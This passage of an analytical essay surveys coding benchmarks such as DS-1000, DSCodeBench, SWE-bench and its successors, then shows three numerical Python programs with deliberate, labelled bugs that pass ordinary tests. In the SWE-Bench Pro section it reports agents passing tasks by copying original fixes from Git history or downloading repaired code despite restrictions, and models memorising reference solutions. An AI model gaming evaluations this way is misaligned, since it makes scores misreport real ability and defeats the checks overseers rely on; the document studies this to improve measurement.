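Better models account for only part of the rise in scores since 2022, because scores also depend heavily on how a model is run. In *Differentiable Mixture-of-Agents Incentivizes Swarm Intelligence of Large Language Models* (2026), the open model gpt-oss-120b solved 42.7% of the problems alone and 65.4% when several copies worked together.

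DS-1000 scores also depend on the format of the prompt. Codex-002 scored 43.3% when it saw the code before and after the gap, but 39.2% when it saw only the code before it. The version now on Hugging Face, *DS-1000 in simplified format*, no longer uses the original gap-filling prompts, and Codex-002 has 38.6% on the project's leaderboard. Claude 3 Opus, a far more capable model from 2024, has only 21.6% on the same leaderboard. It probably failed many problems because its answers were not in the form the grading software expects.

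### What the SciPy problems require

Lai and colleagues print several problems that involve SciPy, and four of them show what a model needs to know. Deleting a matrix's diagonal takes two calls. Another problem is to multiply each column of a sparse matrix by its own number. The `*` sign fails because it means matrix multiplication for these matrices, so the solution is to call `multiply`. A problem about the log-uniform distribution, which DS-1000 counts under NumPy, takes one call to SciPy's statistics module. The last problem is to decide whether two sets of samples come from the same distribution. The model must call the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test and interpret its result, which takes some statistical judgement.

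None of the four requires a numerical decision, such as choosing a method, a grid or a step length, or estimating the error of a result. Four problems cannot represent all 106, but the average SciPy reference solution is only 3.1 lines long, compared with 3.6 for the whole benchmark. Short code can contain numerical decisions. The scheme for the heated rod takes only a few lines of NumPy, and its stability depends on one number in them. SciPy, however, can make most of these decisions itself. For example, its `solve_ivp` function, which solves equations that describe change over time, needs only the equation, the time span and the starting values. It then uses its default method and picks its own steps, with a target relative error of about one part in a thousand at each step.

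The defaults are often good enough, but the default method is a poor choice for some equations, such as stiff ones. The defaults can also distort grading, because a reference solution that uses them includes its own error in the expected value. If the test's tolerance is tight, a program that asked for a more accurate solution could fail while a program that accepted the defaults passed.

### Longer programs in DSCodeBench

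Ouyang, Huang and colleagues intended *DSCodeBench* as a more realistic successor to DS-1000, whose solutions they considered too short, its tests too few and its descriptions badly structured. Like DS-1000, it has 1,000 problems. They cover ten libraries, and 112 of the problems use SciPy.

The researchers took lines from DS-1000's reference solutions and from StackOverflow answers, and searched GitHub for code that contained similar lines. They turned this code into standalone functions and kept those that made at least three library calls and came from projects with at least ten GitHub stars. For each function, a language model wrote a script to generate random inputs, 200 by default, and then wrote a description of the problem. Four of the researchers reviewed and edited the results.

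The table gives averages per problem, as Lai and colleagues counted them for the three older benchmarks and Ouyang and colleagues for their own.

| Benchmark | Problems | Words in description | Lines in reference solution | Tests | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 164 | 23.0 | 6.3 | 7.7 | Written by hand |
| MBPP | 974 | 15.7 | 6.7 | 3.0 | Written by hand |
| DS-1000 | 1,000 | 140.0 | 3.6 | 1.6 | StackOverflow |
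| DSCodeBench | 1,000 | 474.0 | 22.5 | 200 | GitHub |

GPT-4o, the best of the ten models tested, had a pass@1 of 39.2% on DSCodeBench and 45.1% on DS-1000. Ouyang and colleagues conclude that their benchmark, DSCodeBench, is harder. They also found that larger models consistently did better than smaller ones of the same family on DSCodeBench, but not on DS-1000. However, their DS-1000 scores are oddly low. DeepSeek-Coder-33B-Instruct scored 13.6% in their study and 45.4% on the DS-1000 project's leaderboard. They say that models often gave empty or badly formed answers to DS-1000's gap-filling prompts, so some of the irregular results may come from how they ran the benchmark.

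DSCodeBench asks for longer programs, but its descriptions make many of the numerical decisions for the model. One problem asks for a contrastive loss, which is used in training neural networks and measures how well two sets of vectors match. The description lists the steps in order, starting with normalising the vectors and then taking their dot products. Descriptions in the paper's 2025 preprint lacked these lists and averaged 276 words, and GPT-4o scored 20.2%, compared with 39.2% in the published version. Both versions had the same number of problems per library and the same average solution length. Other details may have changed, but the added steps probably explain much of the rise. Without them, a model has to guess which of several reasonable calculations the original programmer had in mind.

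On DSCodeBench, GPT-4o solved 48.2% of the SciPy problems, while Qwen2.5-Coder-32B solved 3.6% of them and 33.6% of the NumPy problems. On DSEffi-Bench, the Qwen model solved 41.7% of the SciPy problems, about the same as its 40.7% on NumPy. Something particular to DSCodeBench's SciPy problems, perhaps the form of the expected answers, may have caused most of its failures there, rather than a lack of SciPy knowledge.

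Running 200 tests instead of one or two makes it much harder for a wrong program to pass by luck. But the expected outputs come from the GitHub code. Ouyang and colleagues checked that this code ran and that the description matched it, but they assumed it was correct. If a function on GitHub integrates an equation with too long a time step, its unstable output becomes the expected answer on all 200 inputs, and a program that solves the equation accurately fails.

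## Repairs to real software projects in SWE-bench

In HumanEval, MBPP and DS-1000, a model writes new code, usually a few lines. Professional programmers spend much of their time changing large programs that other people wrote. SWE-bench tests this kind of work with real repairs to 12 open-source Python projects, such as Django, a framework for building websites, and SymPy, which does algebra. Four of the 12 are scientific packages, so SWE-bench is the most obvious objection to the claim that the best-known benchmarks leave out scientific computing.

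### From a resolved issue to a task

All 12 projects are on GitHub. A user who finds a bug or wants a new feature opens an issue, a post describing it. A programmer with a solution submits a pull request, a proposed set of changes to the code, and the project's maintainers merge it if they approve. A careful programmer also adds tests to show that the problem is fixed.

To build the tasks in *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) collected about 93,000 pull requests and kept the 11,407 that were merged, resolved an issue and changed a test file. They ran each pull request's new tests twice, once on the old code and once with the pull request's changes added. They kept a task only if everything installed properly and at least one test failed the first time and passed the second, which left 2,294 tasks.

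The model receives the text of the issue and the whole project as it stood before the fix. It must produce a patch, a file listing the lines to remove and add. The grading software applies the patch and runs the hidden tests, which come from the original pull request. Fail-to-pass tests, which failed on the old code and passed after the original fix, show whether the patch solves the problem. Pass-to-pass tests, which passed both before and after the fix, show whether the patch has broken something that used to work. Most tasks have only one fail-to-pass test, but the median task has 51 pass-to-pass tests. A patch resolves the task only if every test in both groups passes, and the score is the percentage of tasks resolved.

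One task comes from Sphinx, a program that generates documentation. When a certain setting was on, Sphinx formatted "Other Parameters" sections incorrectly. A model that Jimenez and colleagues trained found the right function, but rewrote it to behave as if the setting were always on. One test generates documentation with the setting off, so the patch failed.

Jimenez and colleagues also tried to exclude tests that depend on a function name found only in the original fix, by discarding tasks whose tests stopped with an import error on the old code. The filter missed some such tasks, including the `get_annotation` task that OpenAI later criticised, whose tests stop with this error.

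### Finding the fault and fixing it

The average project in SWE-bench has 438,000 lines of code in about 3,000 files, and the average reference solution changes 33 of those lines. The model has to find those 33 lines using an issue description of about 195 words.

The models of 2023 could not read a whole project at once, so Jimenez and colleagues used BM25, a standard keyword search, to select files for them. When the selection was limited to 27,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), it included none of the necessary files in almost half of the tasks. Claude 2, the best model, resolved 1.96% of the tasks.

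Claude 2 resolved 4.8% of the tasks when the researchers gave it exactly the files that the reference solution changes, and 5.9% when they showed it only the lines to change in those files and 15 lines on either side. Finding the fault was therefore only part of its difficulty.

Many repairs also require changes in several places. The average reference solution changes three functions, and some change dozens of files. Claude 2's patches changed about one function each. On tasks where its patch had the correct format, Claude 2 changed 19.6 lines on average, while the reference solutions changed 44.1. With the keyword search, the grading software could apply only 43% of Claude 2's patches to the code.

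Claude 2 had to write its patch in one go, without running any code. Today's systems are mostly agents, which can search the project and run its existing tests. A score therefore depends on both the model and its scaffold, the software that connects the model to its tools. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit research group, ran the same models with two scaffolds. GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, scored 37.4% with a plain command line and 52.1% with Codex, OpenAI's own coding tool. The full-size GPT-5.4 gained only about four points, perhaps because a stronger model needs less help.

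### SWE-bench Verified and its flawed tests

Some of the original tasks were impossible because the tests were too specific, the issue was vague or the software environment caused failures. OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the tasks, with three working independently on each, and in August 2024 it released the 500 it selected as SWE-bench Verified. AI companies soon reported scores on it with each new model. By February 2026 the best score was 80.9%. The rise from 1.96% is partly due to clearer tasks and the models having tools.

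In the six months before February 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, and OpenAI investigated whether the models or the tasks were the cause. At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks that OpenAI's model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. The most common fault was tests that require a particular implementation, like the one that imports `get_annotation`. In another 18.8% of the 138 tasks, the tests checked for behaviour that the description did not mention.

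OpenAI's example of this second fault is a task from SymPy. The function `nthroot_mod(a, n, p)` finds whole numbers x for which xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. A user noticed that it misses the answer 0 when a is a multiple of p. For example, `nthroot_mod(17*17, 5, 17)` should include 0, because 17 × 17 and 0⁵ both leave no remainder when divided by 17. Adding a check for whether p divides a can fix this.

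The original pull request resolved two other issues and extended the function to composite values of p, which are products of smaller numbers. With p = 15, for instance, the squares of 1, 4, 11 and 14 all leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 15. SWE-bench's procedure was supposed to combine all the issues that a pull request resolved, but this task's description contains only the one about the missing 0, while the tests cover all three. OpenAI's models often fixed the missing 0 correctly but failed the tests for the other two issues.

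A model that has seen the original pull request can pass such tests. The 12 projects are public, so their code, discussions and release notes are often in training data. One Django task requires a new parameter, `edit_only`, which the description does not ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning on this task that the parameter was probably added around Django 4.1.

OpenAI then tested for contamination directly by having GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns, changing its approach according to their answers. All three could reproduce the reference solution or exact details of the description for some tasks. Given only a task's identification number, Gemini produced the new pattern that a Django fix uses to check usernames. GPT-5 could see the answers while it asked the questions, so it could have given some of them away. OpenAI used another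 model to check the worst cases for this and manually reviewed the examples it published. The test shows that each model had seen some of the tasks, but not how much of its score came from memory.

Later scores allow a rough estimate of how many flawed tasks a model has passed. OpenAI's engineers found faults in 82 of the 138 tasks, and a model that failed only those would score 83.6% on Verified. According to a table in R&D World (2026), Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 scored 95.5% in June 2026. It therefore failed only 22 or 23 of the 500 tasks and must have passed at least 59 of the 82 that OpenAI had described as extremely difficult or impossible for any model or person. A good programmer can guess some unstated requirements from the surrounding code, and a few of the flawed tasks may be easier than the engineers thought. But so many passes are hard to explain unless the model had memorized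 some of the original fixes.

Other estimates of the effect are smaller. According to *BenchChecker* (2026), excluding contaminated tasks reduces the scores of the ten best systems on the Verified leaderboard by up to 11.8% of their value, enough to lower a score of 80% to about 71%. All ten systems lose over 20% on tasks that take one to four hours, and under 10% on shorter ones. Memorization seems to matter most on the hard tasks, which also best distinguish the top models.

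*Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026) is more cautious about contamination, which it found was possible in many places but confirmed in fewer. It also questions a common piece of evidence for contamination, that models name the right file more often on SWE-bench Verified tasks than on tasks from elsewhere. Reviewers chose the Verified tasks for their clear descriptions, which make the right file easier to name.

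### SWE-Bench Pro

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which the data company Scale AI had built to be harder. According to the paper's abstract, the benchmark has 1,865 tasks from 41 projects, some of them private. The public part has 731 tasks in Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript. OpenAI ran the same contamination test on it and found only a few mild cases, and no model reproduced a complete reference solution.

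The best score on the public part rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited this benchmark too. An automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks after examining the descriptions, the tests and the models' attempts. Agents with access to the code investigated these, and a researcher who read their reports judged 200 to be broken. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task and counted 249 broken ones. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the public tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

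Some of these faults lower scores and others raise them. The engineers judged that the main fault in 9.4% of the public tasks was tests that check too little. Faults in roughly another quarter of the benchmark penalise correct work. A score of 80.3% is surprisingly high for such a benchmark, and some models had found ways to pass without solving the problem.

CAIS saw agents copy existing fixes. In some setups, an agent could find the original fix in the project's later history using Git, the standard tool for tracking changes to code, or download the repaired version from the internet. CAIS hid the history and blocked access to GitHub before running its own tests, but warned that stronger models might find other ways around these restrictions. Kadam cites an audit in which models scored "substantially worse" on SWE-Bench Pro after the researchers removed leaked solutions and information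 about the grading.

OpenAI blamed many of the faults on how SWE-bench and SWE-Bench Pro collect their tasks. Programmers write tests for a pull request to check one particular change, and the reviewers already know from the discussion what that change should do. The tests were never meant to judge every possible solution. OpenAI now wants experienced programmers to write tasks and tests specifically for benchmarks.

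### What replaced them in 2026

Benchmarks are now replaced quickly. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, combines several benchmarks into an index for coding agents. According to the version history in its *Coding Agent Index Methodology*, the index started in May 2026 with a selection of SWE-Bench Pro tasks. The company replaced them with DeepSWE in June, and replaced DeepSWE with FrontierCode in October.

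In Datacurve's own comparison, the tests in its DeepSWE benchmark made far fewer mistakes than those in SWE-Bench Pro. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, DeepSWE's 113 tasks cover 91 projects and five programming languages. Datacurve's programmers wrote the tasks from scratch and never submitted the solutions to the projects, so no finished fix is on GitHub. They also wrote the tests by hand to check what the program does rather than how it does it. *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* describes one task, which is to extend a small programming language so that users can take every second or third item from a list. DeepSWE's solutions are about 5.5 times as long as those in SWE-Bench Pro.

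FrontierCode, from the company Cognition, instead judges a change by whether a maintainer would merge it. Maintainers chose the tasks. Version 2.0 has 132 tasks, which Cognition keeps private. An attempt scores zero if it fails any of a set of essential checks or if the agent looks up the original solution. Otherwise it scores between 70% and 100%, depending on less important checks, some of which a language model judges. Cognition's own estimate, in *Introducing FrontierCode*, is that the benchmark's grading errors are 81% below those of other leading benchmarks.

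The stricter standard makes a large difference. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Fable 5 scored 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro in June and 29.3% on the first version of FrontierCode.

Terminal-Bench tests a wider range of work. An agent receives a task and a computer it controls by typing commands, and tests check the result. The benchmark began with 80 handmade tasks, including setting up networks, analysing data and running scientific workflows. Its repeated revisions suggest how many faults even handmade tasks contain. A May 2026 revision fixed 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0, and one agent's score then improved by 12.1%. Version 4.0 fixed another 19 tasks, set a flat time limit of eight hours and removed eight tasks. Two of the removed tasks were so easy that every recent model solved them on all five attempts, and two others had public solutions.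 The November update, version 4.1, corrects tests that had rejected valid solutions.

The best early scores on version 3.0 were about 34%, and the best score on version 4.0 is 67.2%. Newer models probably account for much of this increase, but the repaired tasks and longer time limit must also have contributed.

The table gives the top scores. The FrontierCode and FrontierSWE figures in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) come from Anthropic's own comparison, in which the models did not all run at the same level of effort.

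| Benchmark | Tasks | Where the tasks come from | Top score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | Past pull requests in 12 projects | 95.5% (Claude Mythos 5, June 2026) | R&D World |
| SWE-Bench Pro, public part | 731 | Past changes in 11 projects | 80.3% (Claude Mythos 5, June 2026) | R&D World |
| DeepSWE | 113 | New tasks for 91 projects | 71.4% | Mercor |
| FrontierSWE v2 | 34 | Long technical projects | 69.9% (Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026) | Franzen |
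| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 66 | Handmade tasks | 67.2% (Kimi K3.1 Pro, late 2026) | Artificial Analysis |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 132 | Tasks chosen by maintainers | 49.1% (Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026) | Franzen |

Two of the newer benchmarks include some scientific work. FrontierSWE gives an agent up to 20 hours per task, and Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)* lists scientific computing as one of its five categories. One FrontierSWE task is to train a weather-forecasting model. Judging by names such as `lake-temp-glm`, `biped-contact-dynamics` and `ks-solver-cpp`, a few of Terminal-Bench's current tasks probably require numerical methods. Each benchmark's headline score is an average over all its tasks, so the few scientific ones have little effect on it, though the FrontierSWE leaderboard also gives a separate score for each domain.

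### The scientific packages in SWE-bench

Many of SWE-bench's tasks come from scientific software. Of its 2,294 tasks, 386 come from SymPy, 229 from scikit-learn (machine learning), 110 from xarray (arrays with labelled axes) and 95 from Astropy (astronomy). Together that makes 820 tasks, or 36% of the benchmark, almost as many as the 850 from Django. A model that failed all 820 could score at most about 64%.

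However, most of what such packages do is ordinary software work, and their bugs are often ordinary too. The SymPy task about `nthroot_mod` requires some number theory, but the function works with whole numbers. It has no rounding error and no grid, and each answer is either right or wrong. SymPy does most of its algebra exactly, and without SymPy the share of scientific packages falls to 19%.

In the task astropy-13236, Astropy automatically converted a certain kind of array to a different type of column when a user added it to a table. The reference solution deletes the few lines that did this, and Claude Opus 4.5 could quote the comment above them from memory. In astropy-7606, comparing an unrecognised unit of measurement with Python's empty value, `None`, caused an error instead of returning False. According to *Cross-Context Verification* (2026), the reference solution for this task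 fails the benchmark's own tests.

The same study used one task each from scikit-learn and xarray as examples of sound but difficult problems. In scikit-learn-14894, training a support vector machine, a type of classifier, on sparse data caused a division by zero if the finished classifier had no support vectors, the data points that define its boundary. The repair returns an empty matrix in that case. In xarray-3151, the function that combines datasets failed if an axis was out of order, even when the axis was the same in every dataset and its order did not matter.

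Some bugs do affect scientific results. Astropy can combine several mathematical models into one and report which outputs depend on which inputs. In astropy-12907, this report was wrong when one combined model contained another, and no error message appeared. A scientist who trusted the report could have treated two independent quantities as connected. The fault was in one line, which filled part of a matrix with ones instead of the values already computed. Fixing it requires understanding what the matrix means, but no knowledge of numerical methods.

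Six tasks are too few to estimate how many of the 820 concern numerical methods, especially since studies had picked out most of the six for other reasons. Scikit-learn trains many of its models by repeated approximation, so some of its 229 tasks may well involve convergence or rounding. The pass-to-pass tests can also catch some patches that break an existing calculation.

Mohammadzadeh and colleagues were right that SWE-bench does not test whether a model can turn physics into a sound numerical program. The way the benchmark works is stronger evidence for this than the six tasks. A model starts from a working package and a description of what is wrong with it, and the average repair changes 33 lines. Other people have already chosen the equations, the discretisation and the step length. None of the 12 projects is mainly for solving the equations of heat, fluids or solid materials, and they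 do not include NumPy or SciPy. However, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues' one-sentence description of SWE-bench omits its 820 tasks from scientific packages.

Numerical tasks would fit the SWE-bench format well. If a programmer repaired an unstable numerical scheme and added a test that measures the error on finer and finer grids, the test would fail on the old code and pass on the new, so SWE-bench's procedure would accept the repair as a task. Such repairs are more likely in simulation software, and two later benchmarks, SWE-bench Science and AInsteinBench, take their tasks from scientific projects.

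## Three numerical programs that pass ordinary tests and are wrong

The three short programs below run without errors, return plausible numbers, and pass ordinary tests, each with a fixed input, an expected value and a sensible tolerance. But each program contains a mistake that an engineer would need to find before relying on it.

### A heat program that breaks on a finer grid

This program uses the simple scheme for the heated rod. The rod has length 1 and K is 1, so the equation is ∂u/∂t = ∂²u/∂x². The ends stay at zero, and the starting temperature is sin(πx), a smooth hump that reaches 1 in the middle.

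```python
import numpy as np

def heat(n, steps):
    dx, dt = 1 / n, 0.005
    u = np.sin(np.pi * np.linspace(0, 1, n + 1))
    for _ in range(steps):
        u[1:-1] += dt / dx**2 * (u[2:] - 2*u[1:-1] + u[:-2])
    return u
```

The caller chooses the number of intervals, n, and the number of time steps, but the programmer fixed the length of each step at 0.005. The true temperature, e^(−π²t) sin(πx), keeps its shape as it fades, so the results are easy to check.

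After two steps the true temperature in the middle is 0.9060. The program gives 0.9045 with 10 intervals and 0.9039 with 20, which are 0.17% and 0.23% too low. A test with a tolerance of 1% accepts both. With 10 intervals the program stays reasonably accurate over longer runs, but with 20 intervals it returns nonsense after about 20 steps.

The scheme computes each new temperature as a weighted sum of three old ones. The weights are r for each neighbour and 1 − 2r for the point itself, where r = Δt/Δx². With 10 intervals r is 0.5, so each new temperature is the average of the two neighbours. With 20 intervals r is 2, and the weights are 2, −3 and 2. These still add up to 1, so where neighbouring temperatures are nearly equal, the new one is about right. But if small errors alternate along the rod as +e, −e, +e, the new error in the middle is 2e + 3e + 2e = 7e, so the errors grow sevenfold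 and change sign at every step.

An exact calculation gives nearly the same number. A pattern of the form sin(kπx) is multiplied at each step by

1 − 4r sin²(kπΔx/2)

On the fine grid, the factor is 0.9508 for the hump (k = 1), close to the true 0.9518, but −6.95 for the sharpest zigzag the grid can hold (k = 19). Computers store these numbers to about 16 significant digits, so a zigzag of size 10⁻¹⁶ is likely to be present. Since 6.95¹⁹ is about 10¹⁶, the zigzag grows as large as the original hump in about 19 steps.

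| Steps | True temperature in the middle | Program with 10 intervals | Size of a 10⁻¹⁶ zigzag with 20 intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.9060 | 0.9045 | 0.000000000000005 |
| 10 | 0.6105 | 0.6054 | 0.00000003 |
| 20 | 0.3727 | 0.3665 | 7 |
| 30 | 0.2275 | 0.2219 | 2 billion |

The smooth starting temperature hides the fault for an unusually long time. Trefethen (1994) points out that discretisation errors trigger instabilities more often than rounding errors do. If the rod starts at 1 at a single grid point and 0 everywhere else, one step on the fine grid gives −3 at that point and 2 at each neighbouring point.

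A stability scan catches the mistake. It runs the program for many steps on several grids and checks a property that every true solution has. Here, no temperature can ever exceed the starting maximum:

```python
for n in (10, 20, 40):
    assert abs(heat(n, 200)).max() <= 1
```

The program passes with 10 intervals and fails with 20. Calculating the time step from the grid fixes this. BYU's course notes *PDEs, Stability* give the limit on the step as half the time that heat typically takes to spread across one grid cell. That is 0.005 for the coarse grid and 0.00125 for the fine one. Ten times as many points therefore require 100 times as many steps and 1,000 times as much work, so the engineer may prefer another method.

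Some systems that write solvers with language models already check for this fault. *AutoNumerics* (2026) describes one that runs each program on a coarse grid to remove ordinary coding errors, then on a fine grid, where it treats failures as stability problems and adjusts the time step.

### An integration rule with the wrong order

The trapezoidal rule estimates the area under a curve by cutting it into n strips of equal width and joining the points on the curve with straight lines. In the resulting sum, every point counts fully except the two at the ends, which count half. A programmer who meant to write this rule wrote the following:

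```python
def integrate(f, a, b, n):
    h = (b - a) / n
    return h * sum(f(a + i * h) for i in range(n))
```

Python's `range(n)` stops at n − 1, so the sum counts the left end fully and leaves out the right end. For the integral of eˣ from 0 to 1, the exact answer is e − 1, or about 1.71828. With 1,000 intervals the program returns 1.71742, which is within a tolerance of 0.001.

| Intervals | Error of the program | Error of the trapezoidal rule |
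|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0845 | 0.00143 |
| 20 | 0.0426 | 0.00036 |
| 1,000 | 0.00086 | 0.00000014 |

Doubling the intervals from 10 to 20 halves the program's error, but it cuts the error of the trapezoidal rule to a quarter. To turn this into a number, suppose that the error is C/nᵖ for some constant C. Dividing the errors from two runs removes C, and for a doubling of n it leaves

p = log₂(error with n intervals / error with 2n intervals)

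The observed order of accuracy is 0.99 for the program and 2.00 for the trapezoidal rule, so the program fails a grid refinement test that requires a value near 2.

Because of the lost order, the program needs about 860 intervals to get within 0.001 of the answer, while the trapezoidal rule needs 12. To match the accuracy of the trapezoidal rule with 1,000 intervals, the program would need six million.

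A test that checks only whether the error shrinks can miss a bug. Linge and Langtangen (2020), in *Programming for Computations*, planted a similar bug in a trapezoidal program by giving the right endpoint full weight instead of half. On an integral whose value is about 949, the buggy program's errors with 4, 40 and 400 intervals were 1400, 107 and 10, while the correct program's errors were 369, 4.08 and 0.04.

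They also show why a single error value is weak evidence that a program is correct. In another test, they used the wrong formula for the function to be integrated. With four intervals, the wrong formula gave an error of 0.1 and the correct one gave 0.2. The mistake showed only with more intervals, when the wrong formula's error stayed at about 0.3.

A poorly chosen test problem can also hide the error. Integrating sin x from 0 to π is a natural test, with an exact answer of 2, but sin x is zero at both endpoints, so the faulty program gives the same result as the trapezoidal rule on every grid. Linge and Langtangen recommend avoiding special values such as 0 and 1 in tests because, for example, forgetting to add a term has the same effect as adding 0.

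They also suggest a test that needs only one run. The trapezoidal rule is exact for straight lines, so it must integrate 6x − 4 from 1.2 to 4.4 with only rounding error. The answer is 40.96, but the faulty program returns 37.888 with ten intervals.

Tests of convergence order can contain mistakes too. Linge and Langtangen print a test that doubles the number of intervals from 2 up to 16,384 and compares the last observed order, `r[-1]`, with 2. The comparison is written as `(abs(r[-1]) - 2) < tol` but should be `abs(r[-1] - 2) < tol`. For a first-order program, the left side of the printed version is −1, which is less than any tolerance, so the program passes.

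Even the correct version of the test can reject a good program. The online textbook chapter *Numerical integration* gives an error formula for the trapezoidal rule in which the largest term is proportional to the difference between the curve's slopes at the two ends. If the slopes are equal, that term vanishes and the rule converges faster than second order. KTH's *Verifying Numerical Convergence Rates* defines order only for sufficiently small intervals, so a test on very coarse grids may measure something else.

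### A shock wave that stands still

Burgers' equation is a simple model of a fluid that carries itself along. In regions where the speed u is high, the fluid catches up with slower fluid ahead, and the speed can develop a sudden jump, called a shock. The equation can be written in two ways,

∂u/∂t + ∂(u²/2)/∂x = 0  or  ∂u/∂t + u ∂u/∂x = 0

which are equivalent wherever u is smooth. This program uses the second form with an upwind scheme, which compares each cell with the neighbour that the fluid is coming from:

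```python
def burgers(u, dx, dt, steps):
    for _ in range(steps):
        u[1:] -= dt / dx * u[1:] * (u[1:] - u[:-1])
    return u
```

Suppose 100 cells cover the line from −1 to 1, with u = 1 in the left half and u = 0 in the right half. In the first form of the equation, u²/2 is the amount of u that flows past a point per unit of time. The total must grow by 1/2 per unit of time, because 1/2 flows in on the left and nothing flows out on the right. The region where u = 1 must therefore lengthen at that rate, so the shock moves right at a speed of 1/2.

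In the program the shock never moves, because each cell on the left has the same value as its neighbour, which makes the difference zero, and each cell on the right has u = 0, which makes the product zero. Lecture notes from the University of Maryland use this case to show that a consistent and stable scheme can still move a jump at the wrong speed. The Lax equivalence theorem does not rule this out because Burgers' equation is nonlinear.

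A short test can accept the program and reject a correct one. With cells 0.02 wide, the shock moves only 0.005 in one step of 0.01, a quarter of a cell. The old value is still exactly right at the centre of every cell, so a test that checks those values finds no error. A correct program puts 0.25 in the cell that the shock is entering, the right average for that cell, but the same test would count it as a large error.

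The program also passes a grid refinement test on a smooth problem. One exact solution of Burgers' equation is u = x/(1 + t), which at x = 1 falls from 1 to 0.5 by time 1. The program's error there is 0.0183 with 10 steps and 0.0089 with 20, about half, as it should be for a correct first-order method.

The program leaves the jump at 0 however fine the grid, while the true shock has moved a distance t/2. If the tester has no exact solution and compares each run with a finer one, the results agree perfectly, which looks like convergence.

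The two forms of the scheme show where the fault comes from. The conservative version, based on the first form, needs one different line:

```python
u[1:] -= dt / dx * (u[1:]**2 - u[:-1]**2) / 2
```

At each step, the faulty program adds less to the total than it should. The shortfall is Δt/2 times the sum of the squared differences between neighbouring cells, as you can see by subtracting one update from the other and adding up all the cells. If u falls smoothly from 1 to 0 over N cells, each difference is about 1/N, so the squares add up to about 1/N and the shortfall disappears as the grid gets finer. In a shock, the whole drop happens between two cells, so the squares add up to 1 on any grid.

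A shock that stands still is easy to notice in a plot, but other cases are less obvious. LeVeque (2023), in *The importance of conservation form*, compares the two versions on a jump from 3 to 1. The faulty version moves the shock, because u is not zero to the right of the jump. In the first step, with Δt = 0.01, the total should grow by 0.04, but the faulty version adds only 0.02. Hou and LeFloch (1994), in *Why nonconservative schemes converge to wrong solutions*, proved that such schemes converge to the solution of a different equation, one with an extra source term. They warn that the error is sometimes small at first and hard to detect, but generally grows with time.

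A conservation check catches the fault in one run. At time 1 the total should have risen from 1 to 1.5, and the program still gives 1. The correct version passes on any grid, because whatever leaves one cell enters the next. Lax and Wendroff proved that if a consistent conservative scheme converges, its limit is a solution in which the conserved quantity balances, even across jumps.

That solution can still be unphysical. The Maryland notes give the example of a jump from −1 on the left to 1 on the right. The fluid on the two sides moves apart, so the jump should spread into a smooth ramp, but a conservative upwind scheme leaves it in place. The conservation check still passes because equal amounts flow through the two ends. The same scheme produces the ramp if the starting data include a single 0 between the −1 and 1 values.

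### Simulations that solve a different problem

The faulty shock program accurately solves the wrong equation. Language models make the same kind of mistake more directly, by leaving out a term or using the wrong boundary condition. *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measures how often this happens. It uses 220 simulation requests written for MOOSE, an open-source program for physical simulations, each paired with an expert's input file.

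A MOOSE input file lists every term of the equations separately, so the researchers' software could identify the problem a file describes and compare it with the expert's. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4 Flash each had one attempt per request. Of the files that ran, 41–60% described a different problem from the one requested. For the newer GPT-6 Sol, 68% did.

These rates probably overstate the problem for current agents. The models could not revise their files, and the OpenAI models ran with reasoning turned off. The researchers also had to correct faults in 34 of the 220 expert files before reporting their results.

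The researchers also solved some of the problems and compared the answers. Of 63 files that set up the wrong problem, 56 gave results more than 1% away from the expert's. Six of the 48 files that fully matched the expert's problem were also more than 1% away, perhaps because their grids differed. An ordinary test with a 1% tolerance would have accepted 7 of the 63 wrong files and rejected 6 of the 48 right ones.

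Their check of the equations avoids both mistakes, but it doesn't test stability or accuracy, and it needs a correct statement of the problem. When a model had to use its own reading of the request instead of the expert's, the check sometimes led the model to change correct code to match its misunderstanding.

### What the four benchmarks leave out

The three failures and the cost of avoiding them involve several skills. The table shows how far the four benchmarks test each one.

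| Skill | HumanEval | MBPP | DS-1000 | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a numerical method | In one problem, `find_zero` | Hardly; the problems need a formula or a few simple steps | Partly; the model picks a library call, and SciPy's defaults do much of the rest | Rarely; the package already has a method |
| Stability over a range of inputs | No | No | No; one or two small tests per problem | Only where a project's own tests cover it |
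| Order of accuracy | No | No | No | Only where a project's own tests measure it |
| Conservation | No | No | No | Unlikely; none of the 12 projects is mainly for simulating heat, fluids or solids |
| Cost of the computation | No | No | Partly; some problems forbid loops or dense matrices | No |
| Checking one's own result | No | No; the prompt supplies the tests | No | An agent can do it, but the score does not count it |

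These entries describe how the benchmarks usually work, and individual problems may be exceptions. Exceptions are most likely in SWE-bench, which has 820 tasks from scientific packages. An agent that tests its own work may score higher on DS-1000 or SWE-bench, but neither benchmark checks the quality of the agent's tests.

The gap does not come from the use of unit tests. The grid refinement check for the integration program is an ordinary unit test:

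```python
def test_order():
    e = [abs(integrate(np.exp, 0, 1, n) - (np.e - 1)) for n in (10, 20)]
    assert abs(np.log2(e[0] / e[1]) - 2) < 0.1
```

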